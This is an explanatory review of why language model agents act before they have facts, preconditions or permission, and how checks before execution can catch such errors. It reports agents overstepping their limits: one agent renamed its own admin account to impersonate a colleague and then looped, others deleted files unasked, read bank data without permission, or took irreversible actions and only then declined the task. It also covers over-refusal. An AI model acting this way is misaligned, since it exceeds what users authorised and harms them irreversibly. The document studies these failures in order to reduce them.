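# Premature actions, failed recovery and loops in language model agents

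## How an agent takes a step, and what it needs before it does

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. People use agents to write and repair software, book travel, search company records and operate desktop programs. Because an agent acts as well as answers questions, a mistake can send a message to the wrong person, delete a file or cause a booking to lapse.

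Two weaknesses recur in studies of language model agents. Agents often act before they have the facts, conditions or permission that the action needs. After something goes wrong, they may also carry on as though it had not, or repeat the action that failed. The two weaknesses are connected because acting too early often leaves the agent with a false belief that its later steps build on.

### The cycle

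The model's own part in an agent is narrow: it reads text (in some systems also images) and writes text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. One step runs roughly like this:

1. The harness builds the context, meaning everything the model sees when it chooses its next action. The context normally holds general instructions, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools and the record of earlier steps.
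2. The model reads the context and writes a response. Usually this is some reasoning followed by a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as a search, a file edit or a payment.
3. The harness reads the tool call and runs it.
4. The environment returns an observation: the text of a page, a screenshot, the output of a program, an error message.
5. The harness adds the action and the observation to the context, and either calls the model again or ends the run.

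A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and observations. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's role as a policy, a probability distribution over next actions given the goal and the trajectory so far. The model samples from that distribution, so the same context can produce different actions on different tries.

OpenHands, an open-source harness, is a typical case. It gives the model a command line, a Python session and a web browser (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024, *TheAgentCompany*). At each step, the model receives the history and the current observation and returns the next action, which can be almost anything a person could do with those three tools.

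On each call, the model has only what the harness puts back into the context. A mistaken sentence in the record, such as "I have asked Alex" when the model has not, is therefore part of the input at every later step until something removes or contradicts it.

A harness can give the model a rule as a written instruction or enforce it in code. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) prints the instructions that its harness gives to Thea, an agent for physical tasks. They tell the model to choose one tool call per turn, to update its plan from the latest evidence, to follow each tool's description for preconditions, and to ask the user when the instruction and the evidence are not enough. The model may not follow these instructions. Code can enforce a rule by refusing to run a call that breaks it, but only if a program can test whether the rule holds.

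### The renamed account

One published run from TheAgentCompany shows both weaknesses. The benchmark has 175 tasks set in a simulated software company, with working office software and a chat system in which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the colleagues. The run used Amazon's Nova Pro as the model and OpenHands as the harness. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server.

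Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined the released log in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page in its second browser action, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner". The directory now listed two people with that name. The agent next guessed an address for the repository and another for the company wiki, then ran two web searches, but none of these worked. It then sent a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

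After that, each time the harness prompted the agent to continue, it answered that it was waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes. No repository had been copied, no server was running, and the account still had its new name.

Only two of the 98 agent actions in the log, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. The agent was not ready for either, because nothing in the task permitted edits to the user directory, and it sent the message while the open conversation was with someone other than the intended recipient.

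The screen showed evidence against the agent's belief. The directory listing included the duplicate name, and the conversation header showed who would receive the message, but the agent used neither in its later steps. Wang and colleagues found that agents also failed to act on contradicting evidence in most of the 95 other failed runs they examined. The 81 waiting turns are a loop, meaning repeated action that brings no new information and no progress. The harness had no rule to break the loop, so the agent continued until it reached the run's limit.

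The log shows that the agent renamed its own account, but Xu and colleagues say that it renamed another user. The log is more reliable on this point. They also class the move as a fake "shortcut" around the hard part of the task. Neither the log nor their description is enough to determine why the model chose to edit the directory instead of searching it.

This is a single run by a weak model. Nova Pro completed 1.7% of the benchmark's tasks, against 30.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in that comparison, which newer models have long since overtaken. The run shows the steps involved, but not how often current agents behave this way.

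### Three conditions of readiness

An agent is ready to act when it has the facts the action depends on, the action's preconditions hold, and it has authorisation. A precondition is a state of the environment that must hold for the action to have its intended effect. Authorisation is permission for this particular action, given by the user or a policy, and is distinct from the technical ability to take it. The Nova Pro agent's login let it rename accounts, but nobody had given it permission to do so.

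Each condition can be absent on its own:

- **A missing fact.** A user asks an agent to delete a payment card across several apps. The agent deletes it in one app and assumes that no other app stores a card, without looking. The example comes from *ACCORD* (2026), which found this habit of assuming where the agent could have checked in failed runs on household tasks and everyday apps.
- **An unmet precondition.** A user wants to cancel a flight and take a window seat on the next departure. The plan only works if such a seat exists. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, saw leading models cancel first, discover that there was no suitable alternative, and then tell the user that the rebooking had failed.
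- **Missing authorisation.** An agent helping with a trip phones the airport when the task did not ask for a call, or reads the user's bank activity to help with the budget. Both are examples from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Either might even be helpful, but the user never agreed to it.

Missing facts and missing preconditions can overlap. The travel agent that cancels without checking for a seat, when there is none, lacks both. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An agent that lacks a fact needs to look for it, but if it has looked and the seat is gone, more looking will not help, and it has to find another route or stop. Permission is a separate requirement, since no amount of information about flights shows that the user is happy to have their bank statements read.

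*NAQD Env* (2026), a benchmark in which models must withdraw planned actions when the grounds for them disappear, similarly separates evidential conditions (a fact has support) from authorisational ones (a grant permits the action). It adds a class of impediments that must be absent, such as a safety constraint or an expired exception. Before language models existed, classical planning programs already attached preconditions to every action, and access-control systems tested permissions separately.

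Sometimes the right outcome is for the agent not to act. For these cases, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) requires "investigated non-action", in which the agent must first investigate to establish why it should not act, then stop without causing the side effect. Refusing at the outset is not a safe default because the agent has not established the reason, and acting before the conditions are established is premature.

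Liu and colleagues built their benchmark around this two-sided demand. Each of its 263 pairs contains a task that the agent should carry out and a near-copy with a single change that makes the action wrong. The change falls into one of eight categories. Five are visible before the agent calls any tool: a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints, high stakes, or tools that cannot do the job. The other three, a tool failure, conflicting evidence and a new risk, appear only during the run. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

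Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs, while 13 of the models scored below 50%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't measure today's best, but they show that models outside Nova Pro's class had the problem too. Some agents carried out the irreversible action and only then declined the task, which Liu and colleagues call post-hoc abstention.

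### One problem under many names

"Action-readiness error" is a working name for taking an action while a needed fact, precondition or permission is missing. Researchers have not agreed on a term, and papers on related parts of the problem often use different terminology.

*ACCORD* calls failures "incomplete" when facts are missing. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) covers cases where the agent has not settled which person or object a request refers to, which fits the message to Mike Chen. *ToolGate* (2026) uses the term "state dependency violation" for unmet preconditions, as when a model tries to modify a file without first obtaining the permissions or the file handle it needs.

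Work on authorisation mostly uses "overreach" or "overeager". *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) frames the risk as one of permission instead of capability. An agent can finish its task and still do damage through reasonable-looking actions that the user never sanctioned. In the paper's example, three of four coding agents deleted an old settings file without being asked. *SNARE* (2026) uses "overeager" in the same sense.

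Some terms apply across the three conditions. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses "over-calling" to mean calling a tool when the right move was to call none. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reserves a still broader term, "premature commitment", for an agent that settles early on one reading of its task and so prevents useful revision, which can happen even when no single action is wrong. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use "task insensitivity" to describe models that base their actions on the surrounding context even when the task description is unreadable.

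These terms mean different things, so a rate measured under one cannot be used as a rate for another. The consequences also differ, since an over-called search wastes a little time while an overeager deletion may be permanent.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error.

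Many errors never become failures. The system may never use the faulty part of its state, something may overwrite that part in time, or the system may have enough redundancy to absorb the error. Recovery takes place after an error occurs and before it becomes a failure.

An example from Duan and colleagues shows how an agent's fault can cause an error without necessarily leading to failure. While searching for a flight, the agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. The wrong selection was the fault, and the misplaced text was the error. The agent recognised the problem one step after typing, and three steps later it reopened the airline's site to resume the search. This is self-recovery, because the agent corrected the error without outside help.

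In the Nova Pro run, the fault was the agent's decision to alter the directory. This caused an error in the company's records, which now listed a second Alex Turner. The message to Mike Chen then caused an error in the agent's context, the belief that Alex had received the question. The failure the user would notice was the missing server.

The run also failed on policy compliance. Wang and colleagues count a run as policy-compliant only if every action in it was authorised, so this one failed as soon as the account changed its name, and would have done so even if the real Alex had replied promptly.

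In these strict terms, an action-readiness error is closer to a fault, because it is a choice that makes the state wrong. Agent researchers use "error" more loosely, for mistaken tool calls and unsupported assumptions as well as the states that result, and the working name follows that usage.

### What recovery is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on correction. Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent corrects an error with probability r. A step then leaves an uncorrected error with probability e(1 − r). If a single uncorrected error is enough to ruin the run, and if the steps are independent, the probability of success is

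(1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e = 0.05, one error in every twenty steps on average, the formula gives:

| Share of errors corrected (r) | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 28% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 78% | 61% |

An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step, and never corrects itself, finishes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. If it corrects nine errors in ten, it finishes more than 75% of the time. For a task of a given length, the chance of finishing depends only on e(1 − r), where e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors the agent corrects. Correcting 90% of errors therefore helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. Wang and colleagues note that without correction, even an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has less than a 50% chance of a flawless run once the task reaches 69 steps.

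Duan and colleagues counted 1,403 errors in runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and the agents corrected 725 of them unaided. That puts r near one half, pooled over quite different models and tasks. Using this value in the formula would not give a reliable forecast, because the steps of a real run are not independent, and a failed step changes the odds that later steps succeed. A run can also succeed despite an uncorrected error, or fail because a correction comes too late.

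Wang and colleagues relax the assumption that an error is immediately either fixed or fatal. Their model has three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03. A contaminated run irreversibly fails with probability 0.05, returns to clean with probability r, and otherwise stays contaminated. Because r applies at each step, the agent can make several attempts to fix the same error. Raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not irreversibly failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The input probabilities are illustrative and were not measured on any agent.

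Unlike the simpler formula, the model also shows that recovery depends on how quickly lasting damage occurs, as well as on how quickly the agent corrects itself. The chance that a contaminated run gets back to clean before it fails for good is r divided by the sum of r and the damage rate. With r at 0.25 and damage at 0.05 per step, that chance is 83%. If the damage rate is ten times higher, at 0.5 per step, and r stays the same, the chance falls to 33%. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file does the lasting damage in the same step as the mistake. No later correction can restore the file, so the outcome depends on whether the agent was ready before it acted.

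## Why agents act before they are ready

An agent that acts too early may have failed to detect that something was missing, or it may have detected the gap and acted anyway. Experiments on language models have found both. Researchers have proposed four causes: the context makes one next action look obvious, the model is generally biased toward calling tools, it settles on a choice too early, or it makes assumptions at the start of a conversation and keeps relying on them.

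The evidence for these causes varies in strength. Some comes from interventions, in which researchers change one thing and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Some is only correlational, which makes it a poor guide to a fix, because removing a factor that accompanies early action without causing it would not prevent early action.

### A context that suggests the next action

In their study of task insensitivity, Liu and colleagues tested what models do when they have no usable task. They took 400 decision points from the middle of recorded runs in three simulated environments: ALFWorld, where the agent moves household objects with text commands; ScienceWorld, where it carries out simple science experiments; and WebShop, an imitation online shop. They replaced every copy of the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, current observation and available actions unchanged. They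 told each model that it could either act or ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times at every decision point.

In an experiment that made the task text unintelligible and changed nothing else, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, acted in more than 90% of responses in all three. These models therefore do not need an intelligible task to act.

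Some of these actions, such as opening a cupboard, were harmless because they committed the agent to very little, but others were not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted in 960 of its WebShop responses and acknowledged in 920 of those that the requirements were missing. A second model, GPT-5.4, classified all 920 actions as dependent on the missing details. In another WebShop case, the history showed a click on "grey" on a page selling curtains. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no stated goal, inferred that grey must have been a requirement ("otherwise why click it?") and pressed the buy button.

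When GPT-5.6 Sol acted, its output almost never mentioned the missing task. However, its visible analysis was typically only about 100 characters long, so the omission is weak evidence about whether it had detected that the task was missing.

To see what encouraged the models to act, Liu and colleagues sorted the decision points by whether the context suggested a concrete next step. For example, an agent that has carried a phone to a closed safe has an obvious next step, while one that has just picked up the phone still has to choose where to go. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses where the context suggested a next step and in 28.9% where it did not. The figures were 60.2% and 1.8% in ScienceWorld, and 100% and 89.2% in WebShop. This comparison is correlational, since the two groups contain different decision points that may differ in other ways. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld,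 people also adjusted the grouping after the fact.

Real users don't type "xxxx", so a second test used vague or contradictory task descriptions instead. The agents ran each task from start to finish and could ask questions. Across the five models, the agents asked no questions in 82.2% of the 2,250 runs. In ALFWorld this was often reasonable, because a description cut down to "kettle shelf" still conveys the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%. In ScienceWorld the cuts removed details the agent could not guess, such as which box a result belonged in, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 84.0% to 52.0%. It had 62 ScienceWorld runs that succeeded with the full description but failed with the damaged one, and it asked no questions in 59 of those failed runs.

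### How training could produce the habit

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce recorded responses. Suppose a recording shows an agent choosing options on a product page and then buying the product. A model can learn to predict the purchase by checking the product against the user's request, or by learning that purchases follow option choices. Both methods predict the recording equally well, so the training does not particularly favor checking the request.

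Liu and colleagues looked for this effect by fine-tuning seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They first measured attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. During training, attention to the task description fell overall and attention to the current observation rose. In 20 of the 21 pairings of model and environment, the fall appeared in most of the model's attention heads, the separate units that compute these weights.

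Attention is an imperfect measure, because later parts of the text can carry information that the model has already taken from the task, so the researchers also tested behaviour. They kept the context fixed, replaced the task with a complete new one for which the recorded next action was wrong, and counted how often the model took that action anyway. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2.6% of responses before fine-tuning and 42.9% after. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 0.6% to 14.3%. The rate rose in 20 of the 21 pairings.

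Training caused the extra wrong actions, since the inputs stayed the same while the training changed the model. It is less clear that the fall in attention caused them, because the two were only correlated. Training on examples that restate the task before acting was not enough to prevent such errors. After this training, Qwen3-8B correctly repeated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

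The proposed remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), penalises a model for losing its sensitivity to the task. Negative log-likelihood measures how unexpected a piece of text is to the model, with lower values meaning that the model expected it more. For each training example, TPNLL computes this value twice for the same recorded response: once with the original task (L_src) and once with a similar but different task in its place (L_rep). It then takes the ratio

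ρ = L_rep / (L_src + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means that the response fits its own task much better than the substitute. A frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning supplies a reference ratio, ρ₀, for each example. The full training loss is

L = L_SFT + (λ/B) Σ max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, B is the number of examples in the batch and λ sets the strength of the penalty (0.3 in the main experiments). An example adds no penalty as long as the model's ratio stays at or above the reference.

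TPNLL raised average success on task types left out of training. Across the three environments, the average rose from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. The substitute task has to resemble the original. When Liu and colleagues picked substitutes at random, Qwen3-8B did about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, possibly because the recorded response was already implausible under an unrelated task.

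A version for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards instead of recordings, also helped. It raised Qwen3-4B's success in ALFWorld from 46.7% to 59.4%, and in the other two environments by about four percentage points. But it only partly fixed the problem. In WebShop, Qwen3-4B took the unsuitable recorded action in 10.0% of responses before any of this training, 34.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 28.4% after the modified version. All the retrained models are small and the training was narrow, so we can only guess that GPT-5.6 Sol acquired its habit in the same way.

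### A standing preference for calling tools

*To Call or Not to Call* proposes that a different cause is an offset inside the model that favours a tool call whatever the request. The paper tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call, a benchmark in which some requests need a tool call and others need a different response, such as a question about a missing detail. The models made a call at least 91% of the time when one was needed, but when a call was wrong, they gave the right kind of response only 2% to 42% of the time.

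The paper estimates the offset from the model's internal activity. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few active "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers can often relate these features to behaviour. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Record the active features at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.
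2. Find the features that are more active before tool calls, and those that are more active before requests for information.
3. For each prompt, compute a margin m, the average activity of the call features minus that of the no-call features.
4. Fit the equation Pr(call) = σ(βm + β₀), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, β is the weight on the margin and β₀ is the offset.

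All six models reached even odds of calling only when the no-call features were more active than the call features. When the two were equally active (m = 0), the fitted probability that Qwen3.5-4B would call was 89%. If the balance of features alone settled the decision, β₀ would be zero and that probability would be 50%.

This fit is correlational, and its interpretation depends heavily on where zero lies. Equal average activity does not have to mean equal evidence, because a unit of activity in a call feature may count for more or less than a unit in a no-call feature. The offset appeared in 34 of 36 settings that varied the autoencoder and in all 18 that varied how the margin was computed. It is therefore unlikely to be a fluke of one setting, but these checks do not establish whether equal activity means equal evidence.

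The paper then tried to cancel the offset by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state, sized to shift the margin by −β₀/β. In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.6% where no call was needed and fell from 96.5% to 91.7% where one was, for an overall gain of five points. The intervention had no effect on Gemma-3-4B and made Gemma-3-1B slightly worse overall.

Because this is an intervention, it shows that the chosen directions inside the model influence the decision, at least in four of the six models, but it is weaker evidence for the offset itself. On a second benchmark, the offset correction raised average accuracy in those four models from 78.0% to 83.75%, while a standard steering method that doesn't estimate an offset raised it to 82.75%. The benchmark has only 100 requests, so the one-point difference between the methods means little. Pushing the model away from calling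 seems to help whether or not the size of the push comes from the theory.

The preference also predates the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In the raw version of Qwen3.5-4B, the estimated probability of a call at m = 0 was 96%, higher than in the finished model. Letting the finished model reason before answering raised its no-call accuracy from 36% to 59%, with almost no loss of accuracy when a call was needed. Reasoning strengthened the evidence against calling in the cases where a call was wrong, often by enough to outweigh the preference, but it did not shrink the estimated offset.

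### Settling on a choice too early

If reasoning can overcome a preference for acting, it matters how long the model's choice can still change as it reasons. Okcu, Wang and colleagues measured this in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), using gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. They cut off its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four moves each time. They defined commitment as the earliest point after which the preferred move never changed.

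Across 1,276 decisions, the preferred move settled at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after changing six times on average. When the reasoning explicitly stated the choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words).

The agent could see the whole grid from the beginning, so the experiment cannot show that by settling on a move halfway through, it committed before it had the information it needed. The experiment does suggest that changes of choice often had little to do with changes in what the model could report about the grid. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model factual questions about its surroundings at many points in its reasoning, its accuracy was 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% afterwards. The preferred move changed 682 times in this part of the study, but an answer about the current state became right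 or wrong at the same time in only 14 of those cases.

Interventions gave a clearer result. The researchers added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This always switched the model's preference when it had assigned a probability below 0.7 to the move it eventually made, and did so in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases overall. Reasoning text therefore has a strong causal influence on the action, even late in the process. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its internal activity, but editing that activity to steer the model towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit.

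*When Agents Commit Too Soon* studies how commitment develops over several steps of an agent's run. Its measure, representational commitment, is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal states at a given step, taken over every pair of repeated runs of the same question. The similarity is highest when the states point in the same direction. With Llama-3.1-70B on 100 questions that require searching for facts, greater similarity at step four went with less variation in how many steps the runs took (correlation −0.35). For Qwen-2.5-72B, the correlation was −0.65.

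The text that each run found explains much of this. Runs that had found similar text had similar internal states and later behaved similarly, and the Llama correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for the overlap in text. The correlation was also absent on hard questions. Similarity scores for questions the agent answered correctly overlapped with scores for questions it kept answering wrongly in the same way. The paper therefore concludes that its measure detects stability, not correctness, and cannot show that an agent committed too soon.

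The same paper also tested an instruction, given after three steps, to commit to a strategy. Runs with this instruction varied less than runs with neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 90.2% with the neutral text, too close to count as a difference. If early settling alone caused many mistakes, the instruction should have noticeably lowered accuracy. This was a weak test, however, because the agent already answered 89 of the 100 questions consistently and correctly without the instruction, so it was mostly committing to good strategies. Early settling does occur, but of the four proposed causes, it currently has the weakest evidence of making agents act wrongly.

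### Answering before the user has finished

Users often give their requirements over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then says in later messages how many snowballs he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

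All 15 models did worse on every task when the information arrived in pieces over a conversation, and scores fell by 39% on average. On writing commands to other software, the task closest to an agent's tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.8 to 36.3 out of 100. Models that received all the pieces at once in a list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so most of the drop came from spreading the information over a conversation rather than from rewording it.

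Laban and Hayashi examined the conversations and identified several reasons for the drop. The models offered complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduced more assumptions. These explanations are less certain than the drop itself, but one follow-up test supports them. On four of the tasks, the simulated user repeated every requirement in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when given the same list with no earlier conversation. Since the final message contained all the facts, something in the earlier conversation was still lowering the score.

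Newer models have the problem too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with GPT-4o at 0.193. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that the drop remained when models had access to documents, with every retrieval method it tested.

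Li and colleagues also tested whether the model's own earlier replies caused the drop in scores. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering only about a seventh of the average drop. The effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on writing commands to other software but fell by 0.133 on programming, where an early draft may contain work worth keeping. Among tasks scored as either right or wrong, the change corrected 51% of failed conversations but made 15% of successful ones fail.

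Some of those rescues were luck, because a failed conversation sometimes succeeds when the model tries again. But in a check by Li and colleagues on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edited versions did better than unedited retries. Earlier replies can therefore cause later failures, most clearly when the model has to write a command. But they account for only part of the loss, and deleting all of them would be a bad general remedy.

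### Deliberating too long

An agent can also hold back when it should act. *To Call or Not to Call* tested a one-sentence instruction to ask before acting if necessary details were missing. The instruction mostly replaced unwarranted calls with failures to act. All six models made fewer unwarranted calls, but in five of them, accuracy on requests that needed a call fell by 28 to 56 percentage points. The largest drop was in Ministral-3-8B, from 92% to 36%.

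Extra reasoning can also fail to improve a choice, or make it worse. In the grid experiment, a median of about half the reasoning came after the choice had settled, and so did not change the move. Okcu and colleagues counted 161 occasions on which the model's preferred move changed from an optimal one to a worse one. In 66 of these, the model's answers about its current state were all still correct.

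Stopping an agent's reasoning once it has committed to a choice is hard in practice, because commitment means the agent won't change the choice later, and nobody can confirm that until the reasoning is over. An agent that stopped as soon as its preference looked stable would sometimes stop before a useful correction.

Whether more reasoning helps also depends on the situation. It helped Qwen3.5-4B recognise requests that did not need a tool. In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, but their scores fell by about as much as the other models' scores. The user had not yet sent the details the models needed, so more reasoning could only produce guesses.

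## Checking facts and preconditions before an action runs

The model writes a tool call and the harness runs it, so other software can inspect the call before it runs and stop it if necessary. Some checks need no judgement, such as whether the program named in a command is installed. Other questions, such as which of two reservations a user meant, may be impossible to answer from the data the agent can reach.

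Checks also differ in how strictly they limit the model. A model can ignore a written instruction, so enforcing the same rule in code is stronger. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes a still stronger option, the capability-bound constraint, which the model cannot violate because it lacks the means. For example, the harness might never offer it a delete tool. Removing a tool also removes its legitimate uses, so an agent that sometimes needs to delete files needs a check in code instead.

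### Shell commands

*StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines a hallucinated tool call as one that relies on at least one false statement about the current workspace, such as that a file exists. This suggests testing each statement first and running the call only if all of them are true. *ToolGate* makes similar checks using a written contract for each tool. Its harness keeps a record of verified state and skips any tool whose precondition does not hold in that record. After a call, it tests a postcondition, which should be true if the call worked, and updates the record only if the result passes this test.

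For shell commands, the text instructions that run programs on a computer, Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a verifier from three checks:

1. **Syntax.** The shell's own parser reads the command without running it.
2. **Program.** A standard lookup tests whether the named program is installed.
3. **Flags.** The verifier compares each option in the command with a list extracted from the program's help text and manual.

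Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. A fifth were valid, and the rest were split evenly among four faults: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invented long option and an invented short option. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. It took about 2.5 milliseconds per command and used no model.

All 198 false alarms came from the flag check, when a program accepted an option that the extracted list lacked. For instance, the search program grep accepts the British spelling "--colour", which the list might miss. The syntax and program checks raised no false alarms. They caught half of the errors because Althoubi built the test with four equally common types of fault, and these checks catch two of them. In real use, the share would depend on which mistakes the agent makes.

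The 10.0% false-positive rate could produce many false alarms in practice, because most commands from a competent agent are valid. Suppose that an agent issues 1,000 commands and 5% of them are invalid. The verifier catches about 48 of the 50 invalid commands, but it also flags 95 of the 950 valid ones. Only 48 of its 143 alarms, about a third, are correct. In Althoubi's test, where four in five commands were invalid, 97.5% of alarms were correct.

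A harness that blocked every flagged command would therefore stop about two good commands for every bad one. Althoubi instead lets the syntax and program checks block a command, while a suspicious option only produces a warning that the agent can consider. The verifier also skips one ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters, which cuts the false-positive rate to 7.0%. At a 5% error rate, about 42% of alarms would then be correct. Skipping these options did not reduce detection in the test because none of the invented options had that form, but the verifier would miss any that did.

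Even the blocking checks need exceptions. The program lookup misses user-defined shell aliases and functions, and the parser rejects incomplete fragments. The evidence from real agents is also limited. Althoubi collected 42 commands from a Claude model, all valid, so nobody yet knows what share of real mistakes the verifier would catch.

### Edits that go to the wrong place

A bad command often produces an error message, but a bad file edit can appear to succeed. If someone adds a line near the top of a file after an agent has read it, the agent's request to replace lines 40 to 52 will overwrite the wrong code and report success. Althoubi calls this a silent failure. The editing tool can't detect the mistake from line numbers alone because they don't include the text the agent expects to replace.

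To locate an edit by content, an agent quotes the code it wants to replace. If the file has changed and the quotation no longer matches, the edit fails without changing the file, and the agent gets an error it can respond to.

Althoubi made 640 edits to 224 Python files and altered the files or the edits slightly before applying them. After a one-line shift, edits located by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of files. Edits that required an exact quotation never failed silently but succeeded in only 17.6% of the altered cases. Approximate matching raised success to 97.7% and made silent errors in the remaining 2.3%. Its silent error rate rose to 39.3% for edits with several parts.

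The content used to locate an edit must also match only one place. Exact matching made silent errors in 2.0% of cases when the software accepted the first of several matches instead of refusing. Althoubi's safer procedure applies an exact match only if it is unique. Otherwise, it accepts an approximate match only if it is at least 90% similar and clearly better than the runner-up. This procedure made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the altered single-part edits, while loose matching applied 98%.

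These checks confirm that the computer can carry out an action as written, but not that the action is the right one. For example, a well-formed command can still delete the wrong folder.

### Diagnosis from earlier runs

To detect actions that are valid but out of order or pointless, a checker has to consider the steps that came before. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, trained a detector on recorded runs. It works as follows:

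1. Each distinct action in the recorded runs becomes a node in a graph. A link joins two actions if one followed the other, and carries a numerical summary of what the agent observed in between.
2. The current run, including the proposed action, becomes another node, linked to the actions it contains.
3. A graph neural network, which updates each node with information from its neighbours, predicts a label for the proposed action.
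4. If the label is an error, the agent sees a warning and chooses again.

The labels depend on milestones. For the task "clean a plate and put it on the countertop", the milestones are finding the plate, cleaning it and placing it. There are six labels:

- **No error:** the action leads directly towards the next milestone.
- **Illegal action:** the environment does not accept the action.
- **Repeated action:** the agent has already done this with the same result, a pattern that loop detectors also look for.
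- **Incorrect target:** the agent takes the wrong object or goes to the wrong place.
- **Precondition not met:** the action is valid, but only after another action that the agent has not yet taken.
- **Condition met, action not taken:** the action is valid but does not serve the next milestone, as when an agent has cleaned the plate and then walks to a desk.

The labels are very unevenly distributed, so the detector's high accuracy in some environments can be misleading. The table compares its accuracy with the share of steps that had the most common label, which is the score a detector would get by always giving that label. The agent in these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

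| Environment | Most common label | Share of test steps | Detector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Illegal action | 53.7% | 64.0% |
| TextWorld (text games) | Precondition not met | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | Illegal action | 81.0% | 87.8% |
| TravelPlanner (trip planning) | No error | 92.7% | 92.8% |

In TravelPlanner, the detector was no more accurate than one that never raised an alarm. It did better in the other three, but their "no error" examples came from expert runs. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on an agent's own good steps.

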